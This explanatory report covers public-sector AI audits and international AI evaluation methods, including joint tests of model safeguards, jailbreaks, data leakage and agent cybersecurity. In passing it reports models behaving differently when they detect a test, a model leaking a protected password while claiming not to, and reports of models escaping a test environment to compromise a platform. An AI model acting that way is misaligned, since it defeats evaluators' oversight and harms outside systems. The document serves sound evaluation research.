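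The audit's definition of AI affects these figures. It included simple software bots, and more than half of the systems used only simple models. It left out off-the-shelf tools such as ChatGPT unless an agency had adapted them or built them into another system. The audit therefore provides little information about the products that many officials had started to use by the end of the period.

### The parallel audit of twelve countries

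The Dutch and Norwegian auditors had each examined individual systems closely in a single country. EUROSAI, INTOSAI's European regional organisation, attempted a broader comparison. The audit institutions of Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland took part, and Israel's coordinated the work.

Work began in May 2024. As EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) explains, each institution voted for its preferred topics through an online form. The group settled on nine:

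- for strategy: national plans, budgets and regulatory guidelines
- for infrastructure: computing infrastructure, digital maturity and information security
- for implementation: government projects, staff and skills, and language processing

The coordinators turned these topics into more than 92 questions, which were a mix of yes-or-no, numerical and open questions. Each institution gathered the answers in its own country. To compare the answers to the open questions, the coordinators grouped similar ones under common terms.

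The group met ten times and invited outside speakers. An auditor from Norway, which was not one of the twelve, presented the Norwegian audit to them in December 2024. The first findings arrived that month and the last in October 2025. All twelve institutions could comment on a full draft in January 2026, and the report came out on 11 March.

This arrangement left room for national mandates because the institutions could pursue their own subjects as long as they tried to answer the common questions. Latvia's auditors studied how their government introduced and used AI, France's studied the national strategy, and North Macedonia's looked at opportunities for using AI in the public sector. Italy's audit court has a wide mandate, which it divides among regional chambers and several central offices. Switzerland's AI strategy came from the federal administration, so it did not necessarily bind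 the cantons. Even where an institution could audit local authorities, parts of the work focused on central government.

The judicial powers of the French and Italian courts probably made little difference, because the common questions were about a government's preparations and did not require anyone to decide whether an official was personally at fault.

Six countries had approved a dedicated AI strategy. Latvia, North Macedonia and Slovakia had included AI in broader digital strategies, Albania was still drafting one, and Israel was working through a separate initiative. Lithuania drafted a strategy in 2019, but its government never approved it. EUROSAI gives most of the other results as percentages, but counts are easier to judge because so few countries answered.

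| What the government had | Countries |
|---|---|
| National initiatives for AI infrastructure | 9 of 11 |
| Guidelines on bias, discrimination and privacy | 6 of 8 |
| Published rules or guidelines on AI | 5 of 10 |
| A clearly defined AI budget | 5 of 11 |
| A national survey of AI use across government | 5 of 10 |
| A policy on data privacy in AI applications | 4 of 10 |
| Mandatory cybersecurity rules and training for AI staff | 3 of 10 |
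| A required bias audit before a system goes into use | 2 of 9 |

Every country that answered had a body responsible for AI rules and used outside suppliers for cloud services and computing. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the summary published with the report, adds that all of them lacked AI experts. Many reported that AI had made their work more productive, but they did not consistently monitor their projects, and their indicators often focused more on efficiency than on risk or service quality.

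Governments had thus found it easier to appoint a responsible body and adopt principles than to require a test. EUROSAI similarly finds that ethics often remains a matter of principle, without consistent checks. Audit institutions have also adopted their own standards almost universally, but their practice is much weaker. The finding on bias audits is also consistent with Norway's, since agencies may well not run such a test if nobody requires it.

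### How comparable the answers were

EUROSAI says that not every institution could obtain answers to every question. The number of responses ranges from twelve on national strategies to five on how governments divide their AI budgets. One country's answer can therefore change a result by 8 to 20 percentage points, and two percentages on the same page may be based on different sets of countries.

The figures for computing power were the least comparable. Some institutions gave detailed measures of performance, while others wrote of "thousands of processor cores" or gave no figures. EUROSAI concludes that this information is not enough to judge whether a country has the capacity for its plans. Budgets were also hard to compare because governments differed in how they separated AI spending from general digital spending.

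Grouping the answers also required judgement. The chart of national strategies shows seven of the twelve countries (58 per cent) with dedicated strategies, but in the text six have an approved strategy and one is still drafting. Elsewhere the report gives eight countries as 89 per cent, which implies nine answers, but an accompanying note puts the number at ten. These inconsistencies do not affect the main conclusions, but they are a reason not to rank countries by small differences.

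The same answer can also mean different things. All the responding countries had a formal policy on sharing data between ministries, but six of eight named legal and governance obstacles among the reasons ministries did not share it. Five of the six countries that answered a question about security incidents in AI projects reported none in the past year, which could mean either that none occurred or that none were detected.

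Readers can check only some of the national work behind the answers, because the report reproduces national audit reports from only six of the twelve countries. One more institution planned to publish by the end of 2026, and the other five had not confirmed that they would publish. One of the national reports dates from April 2023, a year before the project began, so not all twelve institutions were starting new audits to a common plan.

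The parallel audit worked best for asking the same questions in very different administrations. Its results support broad findings, for example that few of these governments require bias audits. The Dutch audit covered far fewer systems, but it applied the same requirements to all nine and published which systems failed. An agency that wants to know what to correct will learn more from the Dutch approach.

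### Guidance without an INTOSAI standard

INTOSAI has no formal standard (ISSAI) on auditing AI. The white paper and the Dutch framework are not INTOSAI documents, and neither has gone through the due process required for a formal standard. INTOSAI has optional guidance on auditing information systems in general. The ordinary ISSAIs also apply, since most audits of AI are performance or compliance audits. These standards require auditors to gather sufficient evidence and keep good files, but they don't specify which error rates to compare.

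The October 2025 congress's decisions on standards left this gap open. It endorsed continuing INTOSAI's existing development plan, whose 2023 draft did not propose a standard on AI. The next regular congress is due in 2028, so a new ISSAI on AI is unlikely before then.

In *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, outside researchers Brand and Hoffmann (2025) also find gaps in existing methods and call for guidelines on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The white paper first appeared in 2020, before ChatGPT, when the typical government model sorted cases or predicted a number.

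Because there is no standard, the five institutions could revise their paper after three years without waiting for a congress, and Norway could add questions and a scoring system without anyone's permission. But there is also no common minimum, so two institutions can both report that they audited an algorithm for fairness when one calculated error rates for different groups and the other only asked whether the agency had a policy. INTOSAI could require auditors to state which tests they ran and why, and leave the tests themselves to guidance that is easier to change.

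### Auditing the use of AI and testing a model

Suppose a ministry uses a commercial language model to draft letters about disability benefits. Its auditors would ask who approved the system, whether it protects claimants' data, how often the letters contain mistakes and whether an official checks them. An AI safety institute might test the same model to see whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The ministry could manage the system well or badly whether or not the model had dangerous abilities.

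The auditors take their criteria from benefits law, data protection rules and the ministry's own goals, and they can check whether a letter is right by comparing it with the claimant's file. The institute rarely has a complete list of correct answers, because it is looking for abilities that the developer may not have intended and that may appear only after extensive capability elicitation. The institutes' approach to this problem in their joint tests of frontier models is separate from anything the auditors have tried.

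Access also differs, because an auditor normally has a legal right to the ministry's records, but the model's developer is a private company. Under the Norwegian framework, auditors therefore check whether the agency obtained documents on the training data and performance from its supplier. They can criticise an agency that failed to ask for these documents, but that does not show how the model behaves. This limitation will matter more as governments buy more of their AI. In the parallel audit, most countries already relied wholly or partly on outside suppliers to develop language technology.

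Some of the auditors' methods would still be useful to the institutes. Auditors and institutes both need to keep test material separate from training data, define their terms before comparing results and record enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. The auditors' experience with these tasks is more relevant here than their findings about ministries.

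## What have the AI safety institutes agreed about how to evaluate models?

The AI safety institutes have agreed on eight general principles for evaluating models and on one detailed guide, which covers tests that software can grade. The guide recommends grading every model in the same way but allows prompts and settings to differ between models, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. It is voluntary, and the institutes wrote it for outside evaluators. It does not cover AI agents, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps its users.

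### From safety to measurement

The American institute founded the Network in November 2024, according to NIST. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it built on a statement of intent about AI safety science from the Seoul summit that May. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the Network's original mission as advancing the science of AI safety by sharing resources and testing models together.

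In early December 2025 the American institute hosted the members in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. The members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and made Britain the coordinator. In February 2026 they published the points they agreed on and the questions they had not settled. They met again in Seoul in July, alongside another research conference, and completed their first guide.

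The UK government attributed the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In its announcement, it linked measurement to public trust, and trust to AI adoption, new jobs and growth. It used the word "safety" only in the Network's former name and did not explain why the members had removed it.

The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported the Network's decision to drop the word as part of the same trend. NIST later changed the name of its AI Safety Consortium, which helps develop guidelines, to the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. It cited "newly expanded goals" that include innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

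Critics see such changes as a retreat. *Position* (2026), which argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims governments now rely on, groups the renaming of the British and American institutes with the changing titles of the international summits, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It accepts that each change had its own cause, but sees a common move away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. The Network's new name fits that pattern. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the Network's coordination increasingly nominal and notes that the United States had left the joint tests. UK AISI does not list the United States among the participants in the third joint exercise, but the Americans hosted the San Diego meeting and strongly influenced what followed.

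The members' publications are better evidence of what the organisation does than its name, and they present evaluation mainly as a basis for trust and adoption. The same methods can also serve safety, though. A test of whether a model can find flaws in software works the same way for a bank that wants to fix its systems and for a government that fears an attack. The change of emphasis probably affects which kinds of test the members write about first more than it affects the methods.

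### Eight principles and five open questions

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists eight areas of agreement:

1. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
2. They should report their methods and choices so that others can replicate the results.
3. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and set up the test accordingly.
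4. They should check the quality of their work, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
5. They should describe each evaluation separately, including the capability elicitation they carried out.
6. They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
7. They should strengthen the validity of results, for example by estimating uncertainty and testing under realistic conditions.
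8. They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere.

Few evaluators would object to any of these, and most would apply to any scientific test. The third has the largest direct effect on scores, and the members returned to it in detail in July.

They also named five questions they had not agreed how to answer. By July, according to AISI, individual institutes had written papers on three of them.

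| Open question in February 2026 | Paper by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should an evaluation start from a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm? | None listed |
| What should evaluators put first when resources are limited? | France: start from the decision that the results will inform, and use quick tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile |
| What information should evaluators share? | Canada: a case for openness with some exceptions |
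| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, such as a model together with its tools and filters? | Singapore: identify the relevant risks, build realistic test environments and combine human with automated grading |

These papers give the views of single institutes, so the questions are still open for the Network as a whole.

### The July guide, step by step

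*Best Practice*, the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations of large language models, in which software grades the answers, often with the help of another language model. It is for evaluators who use existing benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks. To see how its steps fit together, suppose a hospital asks an outside evaluator which of two models is better at recognising dangerous combinations of drugs.

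The evaluator first sets the objective, which affects every later choice. Here the objective is to compare two models for checking prescriptions. The hospital also has to say which mistakes matter more. If missing a dangerous drug combination is worse than a false alarm, the evaluator should give more weight to the share of dangerous combinations each model finds.

The evaluator next defines what the test should measure, which the Network calls the measurement construct. "Medical knowledge" would be too vague. "Recognising dangerous interactions between two drugs in adults" is more precise, and it makes clear that the test does not measure whether the model can calculate a dose. The evaluator should measure distinct skills separately, such as knowing the interactions and reading an untidy prescription, because a low combined score would not show which skill the model lacks. The evaluator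 also needs to explain why the chosen questions measure the intended skill and how they relate to real use.

The evaluator can then survey public benchmarks and look at individual questions where possible. A benchmark is of little use for comparing good models if they all score near the top, which is known as saturation. Scores can also be too high because a model was trained on the questions, and keeping questions or answers private reduces that risk. A human baseline makes scores easier to interpret. For example, a model that scores 80 per cent does better than pharmacists if they score 60, but worse if they score 98.

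The Network holds that evaluators have to justify using automated grading. They may favour tasks that software can mark easily, such as multiple-choice questions, when a hospital, for example, may really need a model that writes clear warnings. Evaluators should therefore compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

The next step is to design the protocol, which covers the questions, the wording of prompts, how the evaluator queries the model and how the answers are scored. The Network gives three principles for this step: results should be comparable between models or over time, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. To resemble real use, the hospital's evaluation might present prescriptions in the format its pharmacists see.

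Capability elicitation follows, as a series of experiments with prompts and settings. An evaluator who tunes a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score risks overfitting, much like a developer who tests a model on its training examples. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

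- two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves
- 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings
- 20 to 30 per cent for the final test, which the evaluator should not look at while tuning

The Network adds that these percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set usually matters more. A benchmark of 100 questions might leave 30 for the final test. A model that answers 21 of these correctly scores 70 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 86 per cent. A second model would have to score much higher before the evaluator could be confident that it was better. Careful elicitation therefore means using a large benchmark or accepting a less precise result.

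The evaluator also has to record the settings. Higher reasoning effort lets the model do more computation before it answers, which generally improves performance but costs more. Companies that host the same model may run it differently enough to change its capabilities. The evaluator should also report whether the model's safeguards were on, because a refusal can be mistaken for inability.

The advice on code and test runs is ordinary good engineering. Evaluators should number each version of the evaluation, start with small runs to catch faults, and keep full logs of the inputs and outputs of both the tested model and any model that graded it. Without the model version and settings, someone reading the logs a year later may be unable to reproduce the result.

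Debugging continues throughout the evaluation, and evaluators should read transcripts to catch cheating, refusals and misunderstood instructions that an average score would hide. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and the Network warns that it can do so without mentioning the test. Evaluators should compare early results with published scores, because a large difference may mean that the host is running the model badly.

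### The same grading, but not always the same prompts

Evaluators who use the same benchmark questions can still produce scores that aren't comparable, so the Network separates how answers are graded from how they are obtained. Grading should always use the same criteria and the same graders for every model. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

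Evaluators have to use the same scoring rule because different rules can give the same model very different results. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of answering a question correctly on each of five independent attempts. Its expected average score is 20 per cent. If one success is enough, a rule known as pass@5, its chance of getting credit is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If more than half of the attempts must succeed, the chance is about 6 per cent.

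Using the same prompt for every model can make a comparison misleading. Suppose the hospital's evaluator first tells both models to reply with only a single letter. The evaluator then tunes a prompt for each model on separate questions, and finds that Model B does much better when it can write out its reasoning before choosing a letter. The figures in this example are invented.

| Correct answers in the final test | Model A | Model B |
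|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for both models | 78% | 66% |
| Best prompt found for each model | 79% | 88% |

The answer key is the same in both rows, but the ranking reverses. If the hospital saw only the first row, it would choose the less capable model. If the questions had been about making a weapon, a government that saw only the first row would have underestimated Model B by 22 percentage points. The identical prompt tested how well the models answer without written reasoning, which neither the hospital nor the government had asked about.

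The first row would still be the right one for some purposes. For example, Model A is the better choice if the hospital's software accepts only a single letter and can't be changed. An evaluator who reports both results, with the prompts, lets readers use the one that fits their situation.

When evaluators use different prompts for different models, a fair comparison requires similar effort on each. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts on one model and two on another may measure little more than the difference in effort. The Network asks evaluators to record what they tried, what they discarded and why, but it sets no minimum effort or rule for when to stop. Two institutes can still get different scores for the same model because they elicited its abilities differently, though their records would help explain the difference. For joint work, members could also agree in advance on how much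 effort to put into each model, such as the same number of prompts or hours.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to an American text on which the guide draws. Its researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that AI agents could fail or act differently when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. The same agent also often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. A single common prompt is therefore only one of many the evaluator could have used. The comment recommends repeating each task, varying the wording, and reporting a model's consistency alongside its accuracy. The Network does advise several trials for each question, but mainly to reduce uncertainty about the score. A score of 80 per cent does not distinguish a model that always fails the same questions from one that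 fails different questions each time.

Using the same grader for every model can still produce wrong scores. A scoring program that looks for a letter at the start of the reply would consistently mark Model B's reasoned answers wrong. The Princeton researchers also found errors in the answer key of a customer service benchmark, which made agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. The Network's advice to check the grader against human judgement is therefore as important as its advice to use the same grader for every model.

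### What the guide leaves out

The Network limited its first guide to existing, automatically graded tests, mostly of capabilities. It excluded the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results, along with these kinds of testing:

- red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, including ways past its safeguards
- evaluations of agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks
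- assessments that need experts to judge whether a model can do specialised professional work
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with a model's help and without it, for example with only an internet search
- open-world evaluations, a field that the Network describes as still emerging

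Much of the testing that governments set up the institutes to do falls into these categories, including the British institute's early work on safeguards and on models that act on their own. A benchmark can show that a model knows a lot of biology, but an uplift study is needed to find out whether that knowledge helps a novice in a laboratory.

Excluding interpretation also limits how comparable the guide can make institutes' results. Two institutes could get the same score and disagree about whether it is alarming, and the guide gives them no common way to resolve the disagreement.

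The Network says it made this choice because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first, since these are cheap to repeat and easy to apply to many models. These tests were also the easiest to agree on, because advice on public benchmarks need not reveal a company's secrets or a dangerous technique, and it does not require governments to decide how much risk is too much. Two of the questions left open in February, on risk models and on what to share, could require choices about disclosure or acceptable risk.

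Audit institutions also began with something easy to agree on, the Lima Declaration's demands on governments. The Network's guide is for third-party evaluators, so its members could likewise agree to it without changing their own work. But unlike the auditors, who started with independence, the institutes started with methods and have not set common conditions for an evaluator's independence. This may be because an institute without regulatory powers has little authority to demand independence for anyone.

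### How much comes from the American draft

The document most similar to the July guide is NIST AI 800-2, the American institute's draft on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST announced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The practices are voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at AI developers, third-party evaluators and organisations that use AI. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

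The Network acknowledges that its guide draws on the American draft and refers to the draft about ten times. The guide closely follows the draft's first two parts. Both start with objectives and benchmarks, then cover the protocol, tracking results and debugging. The guide's three principles for a protocol are also in the draft, which has a fourth, "performance optimization", the American term for elicitation. The main structural difference is that the guide has no counterpart to the draft's third part, which covers statistical analysis, sharing data and how to word claims.

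The American institute, CAISI, had influence before either text appeared. It hosted the San Diego talks, and NIST wrote in February that the resulting consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts".

Other members contributed too. The guide takes its three-way division of questions from the British institute's elicitation protocol and recommends the British testing software Inspect alongside Singapore's Moonshot. It cites Singapore's starter kit for testing applications several times and mentions the European Union's code of practice. Its bibliography lists no publications by the Australian, Canadian, French, Japanese, Kenyan or Korean institutes, although their staff may have helped write the guide.

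*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between setting the rules of an evaluation, such as its metrics and scoring, and contributing tasks or languages within rules that others have set. The paper applies this distinction to the Network's joint tests, but it is also useful here. The members with the most testing experience supplied most of the framework, which is a reasonable way to get sound technical advice quickly. The drawback may be the choice of subjects. The July guide has no instructions corresponding to the February principle on languages and cultures, a principle that probably matters most to members whose languages existing benchmarks cover poorly.

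INTOSAI also saved years of work by borrowing, but the financial audit standards it adopted were already widely used in the accounting profession. The Network relied on a draft that NIST had recently opened for comment, and the guide's bibliography still cites the initial public version. If NIST changes the draft substantially, the Network will have to decide whether to follow.

### Voluntary guidance and the work on agents

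The July guide is voluntary. The Network has not defined what an evaluator must do before claiming to have followed it, whereas INTOSAI defined this for its own standards in ISSAI 100. The institutes also do not commit in the guide to using it themselves. A company that hires an evaluator could still require compliance in the contract. Some of the same ideas are requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which model evaluations must demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

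The members plan to agree on further best practices, particularly for agents, but AISI gave no date. Their third joint exercise, in 2025, was already meant to work towards common practices for testing agents. For now, the July guide refers evaluators to the American draft and other outside publications on the subject. A common guide would have to cover the tools an agent may use and the sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it from affecting other systems. A weak sandbox can harm outsiders as well as spoil a result. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face.

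Since the Seoul meeting, new official work on methods has come from national programmes, especially in the United States. In late July 2026, NIST launched the programme that PYMNTS describes, which addresses the contamination problem directly by testing models on data they have not seen. It starts with models that process both images and text. In August, NIST (2026) opened another draft for comment, NIST AI 200-2, on customised evaluations. This draft and NIST AI 800-3, which proposes better ways to calculate the uncertainty of benchmark scores, cover some of what the Network left out. The Network could build on them as it built on NIST AI 800-2, which would extend American influence over the common methods.

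Outside evaluators have meanwhile proposed conditions for their independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared in September after the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. They also want to bar AI companies from owning the evaluators or making payment depend on the findings. An evaluator could follow every step of the Network's guide without meeting any of these conditions.

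## What did the institutes learn from testing the same models together?

The institutes learned more about their tests than about the models. In three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, AI graders disagreed with human graders on up to 41 per cent of tasks, translation errors changed the meaning of some prompts, and faulty test environments probably made some agents look less capable than they were. The institutes have not published the comparison that would show whether two of them get the same score from the same test on the same model.

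### Three exercises in nine months

Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published Network exercise after July 2025. Some members have also worked in pairs to test models. UK AISI and the US government ran several joint tests before the Network first met. Singapore and Korea tested whether agents leak data while doing 12 routine office and customer service tasks. Singapore AISI reports that agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data.

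The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first testing exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the exercise a proof of concept. The institutes tested a Llama model, which anyone can download, to start comparing their approaches.

In the second exercise, held in February 2025, Singapore and Japan led tests of whether models' safeguards work in different languages, and Britain led tests of cybersecurity skills. Singapore and Britain led the third exercise, on AI agents, which covered data leakage, fraud and cybersecurity. The table draws on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) and two longer reports, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*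 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

| Part | Models | Test | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, safeguards | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | On average, 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable |
| February 2025, cybersecurity | Mistral Large | 40 tasks in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each | No success rates in the Network's report |
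| July 2025, leakage and fraud | Two unnamed agents | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Average pass rates of 46% and 23% |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models | 40 hard tasks and 79 easier ones, with ten attempts at each | Success rates of 10.5% and 8.2% on the hard tasks, 67.5% and 56.5% on the easier ones |

In the February safeguard tests, an answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. Models' scores in other languages were within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. Models were worst at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. The institutes did not say which model got which score, because they were mainly interested in the methods.

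### When an AI model does the grading

In both language-based tests, an AI model graded the answers and people who spoke the language graded them again. In February, the human and AI graders disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent of answers), Telugu (15.0 per cent) and Mandarin (10.6 per cent). They disagreed on 5 per cent of answers or less in four of the ten languages.

Disagreement was greater in July, when the graders had to judge everything an agent did during a task. It ranged from 15 to 36 per cent for one AI grader and from 23 to 41 per cent for the other, depending on the language. The models and tasks had changed too, so the increase does not measure exactly how much harder agents are to grade.

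In many of the errors, a model gave a warning and then the harmful information anyway, and the AI grader counted the warning as sufficient. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The AI grader rated the secret as safe.

An overall disagreement rate can make such errors look less serious than they are. Japan's institute published a full breakdown for 400 answers from each model. For the first model, human graders found 81 unacceptable answers, and the AI grader identified only 41 of them. It didn't mark any acceptable answers as unacceptable, so the two disagreed about acceptability in just 10 per cent of cases. But a report that relied on the AI grader would have put the share of unacceptable answers at 10 per cent, compared with the human graders' 20 per cent.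 For the second model, the AI grader identified 11 of 30.

The Japanese graders could see the AI's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them agree with it more often. In July the institutes kept those verdicts off the main grading sheet. Human graders also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Several languages had only one or a few graders in February, so some of the measured disagreement may come from human error.

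### How translation changes a test

A translated prompt can test something different from the original. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds harmless. In another prompt, the translator changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it did not recognise the word as English.

Translating a test prompt can change its right answer, even if the translation is good. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, and T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada. As a result, a prompt that asked for one of his poems as an example of copyright infringement no longer tested what its designers intended.

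Translation was even harder for agents because their tools contain code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail. The institutes did not separately measure how much such errors changed the scores. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the differences between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, but a badly translated prompt may itself lead a model to write something different.

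Weak language skills can also make an agent look safer than it is. One agent scored 8 percentage points better on data leakage in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute found that the agent had often failed to use its tools in Farsi, so it could not carry out harmful instructions even when it tried. The institute expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

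The July scoring rules could also make agents look less safe than they were. An agent that could not complete a harmless task failed the test, just like one that leaked a password. When tested in English, agents did not complete about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. France's institute therefore recommended separate pass rates for harmful requests, harmless requests, and harmless requests with malicious instructions hidden in the material.

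### Prompts, settings and broken environments

The July cybersecurity tests are the best evidence on how an evaluator's choices affect scores. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models, labelled E and F, on tasks in which an agent must solve a security problem to find a hidden piece of text. The 40 hard tasks came from the Cybench benchmark and the 79 easier ones from Intercode. The institutes first ran both models with common settings, then changed one setting at a time.

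| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions on how to reason | On Intercode, Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% or 62.8%, and Model F from 56.5% to 55.6% or 50.8%, depending on the prompt |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F changed little |
| Token limit doubled from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
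| Python tool removed | Success fell somewhat, and token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F |

The institutes also fitted a statistical model to all the cybersecurity results and found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool. Agents usually worked around a missing tool, for example by running Python from the command line.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At higher temperatures, Model E tried more varied approaches but succeeded less often. Model F was less sensitive to temperature, possibly because other settings excluded unlikely words. The summary by Seah and colleagues swaps the two models, but their detailed results show that Model E's success rate fell. Korea's institute varied the temperature between 0 and 1 for one agent in the fraud and leakage tests and found no significant difference.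 Evaluators therefore can't assume that a temperature that suits one model will suit another.

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a token limit determines how long an agent can keep working. Model E reached the limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model was repeating itself. Model F often stopped well before the limit without solving the task.

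Unlike the July tests, the February tests stopped an agent after 100 messages. In July, failed attempts with the standard prompt averaged 133 messages and successful ones averaged 28. A 100-message limit would probably have stopped many of these models' failed attempts and relatively few of their successful ones, but it could be much too low for an agent that works productively for longer.

Some attempts failed largely because of faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. The faults did not cause all of these failures, but the true success rates may have been higher than those measured.

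### When is a difference between two scores real?

Chance can also make two institutes' scores differ. Suppose institutes A and B each test the same model on 200 different items drawn from the same large collection. The model passes 60 per cent of A's items and 68 per cent of B's. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 200) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

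Dividing the 8-point gap by its standard error of 4.8 gives a *z* of about 1.7. This is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the gap may be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 points.

If both institutes had used the same 200 items, they should compare the results item by item. A hard item is hard for both, so it tells them little about whether their methods differ. Only the items with different outcomes do. The results might look like this:

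| | Passes in B's test | Fails in B's test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in A's test | 108 | 12 |
| Fails in A's test | 28 | 52 |

The pass rates are still 60 and 68 per cent, but the outcomes differ on only 40 items. If the institutes' methods were equivalent, those 40 should split roughly evenly, but they split 28 to 12. McNemar's test for paired results gives *z* = (28 − 12) / √40, or about 2.5, so the same 8-point gap is now unlikely to be due to chance. If the outcomes had differed on 100 items, split 58 to 42, *z* would be only 1.6 and pairing would have helped much less.

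Institutes using separate items would each need about 560 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points. If they shared items, about 245 would be enough, assuming the same level of disagreement as in the table.

Showing that two institutes' results agree takes more data than showing that they differ, because a measured gap small enough to be chance could still hide a large true difference. Even if their true pass rates were identical, the institutes would need about 1,600 items each if they used different items, or about 700 if they used the same ones, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rates are within 5 percentage points of each other.

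The July test of leakage and fraud was much smaller. One agent passed 57.1 per cent of its 156 tasks in English and 47.4 per cent in Farsi. The difference also gives a *z* of about 1.7 if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples. The Farsi tasks were translations of the English ones, so comparing each task with its translation could have been more informative, but the institutes reported only the overall rates.

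Repeating each task also matters because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. On Intercode, Model F had such mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks, and Model E on 39. The uncertainty in their success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. More attempts make the score on those tasks more precise, but they do not replace a larger variety of tasks, so ten attempts at 40 tasks are not equivalent to one attempt at 400.

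### Did the institutes reproduce one another's results?

The February exercise came closest to a test of reproducibility. Singapore ran the safeguard tests in all ten languages, then Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia repeated the Mandarin ones. They used the same test settings but slightly different inference environments, meaning the hardware and software that run the model. This was a good way to find out whether the environment affects the score, but Vij and colleagues do not compare the repeated scores with Singapore's. Singapore also repeated its own tests, three times in English and twice in Japanese, and considered the results consistent enough to use a single run for the report.

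In July, the three institutes that ran the cybersecurity tests used the common settings partly to make sure their systems matched. They then divided the remaining variations among themselves and analysed the results together. The published figures compare models and settings, not institutes. In the other part of the exercise, France used a different model and grading prompt, while Korea varied the temperature and model size. Both usefully extended Singapore's tests but did not try to reproduce them.

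The report gives two English pass rates for one agent on the same tests, 57.1 per cent in Canada's chapter and 60 per cent in France's. The two institutes may have treated ungradable answers differently, but neither explains the gap.

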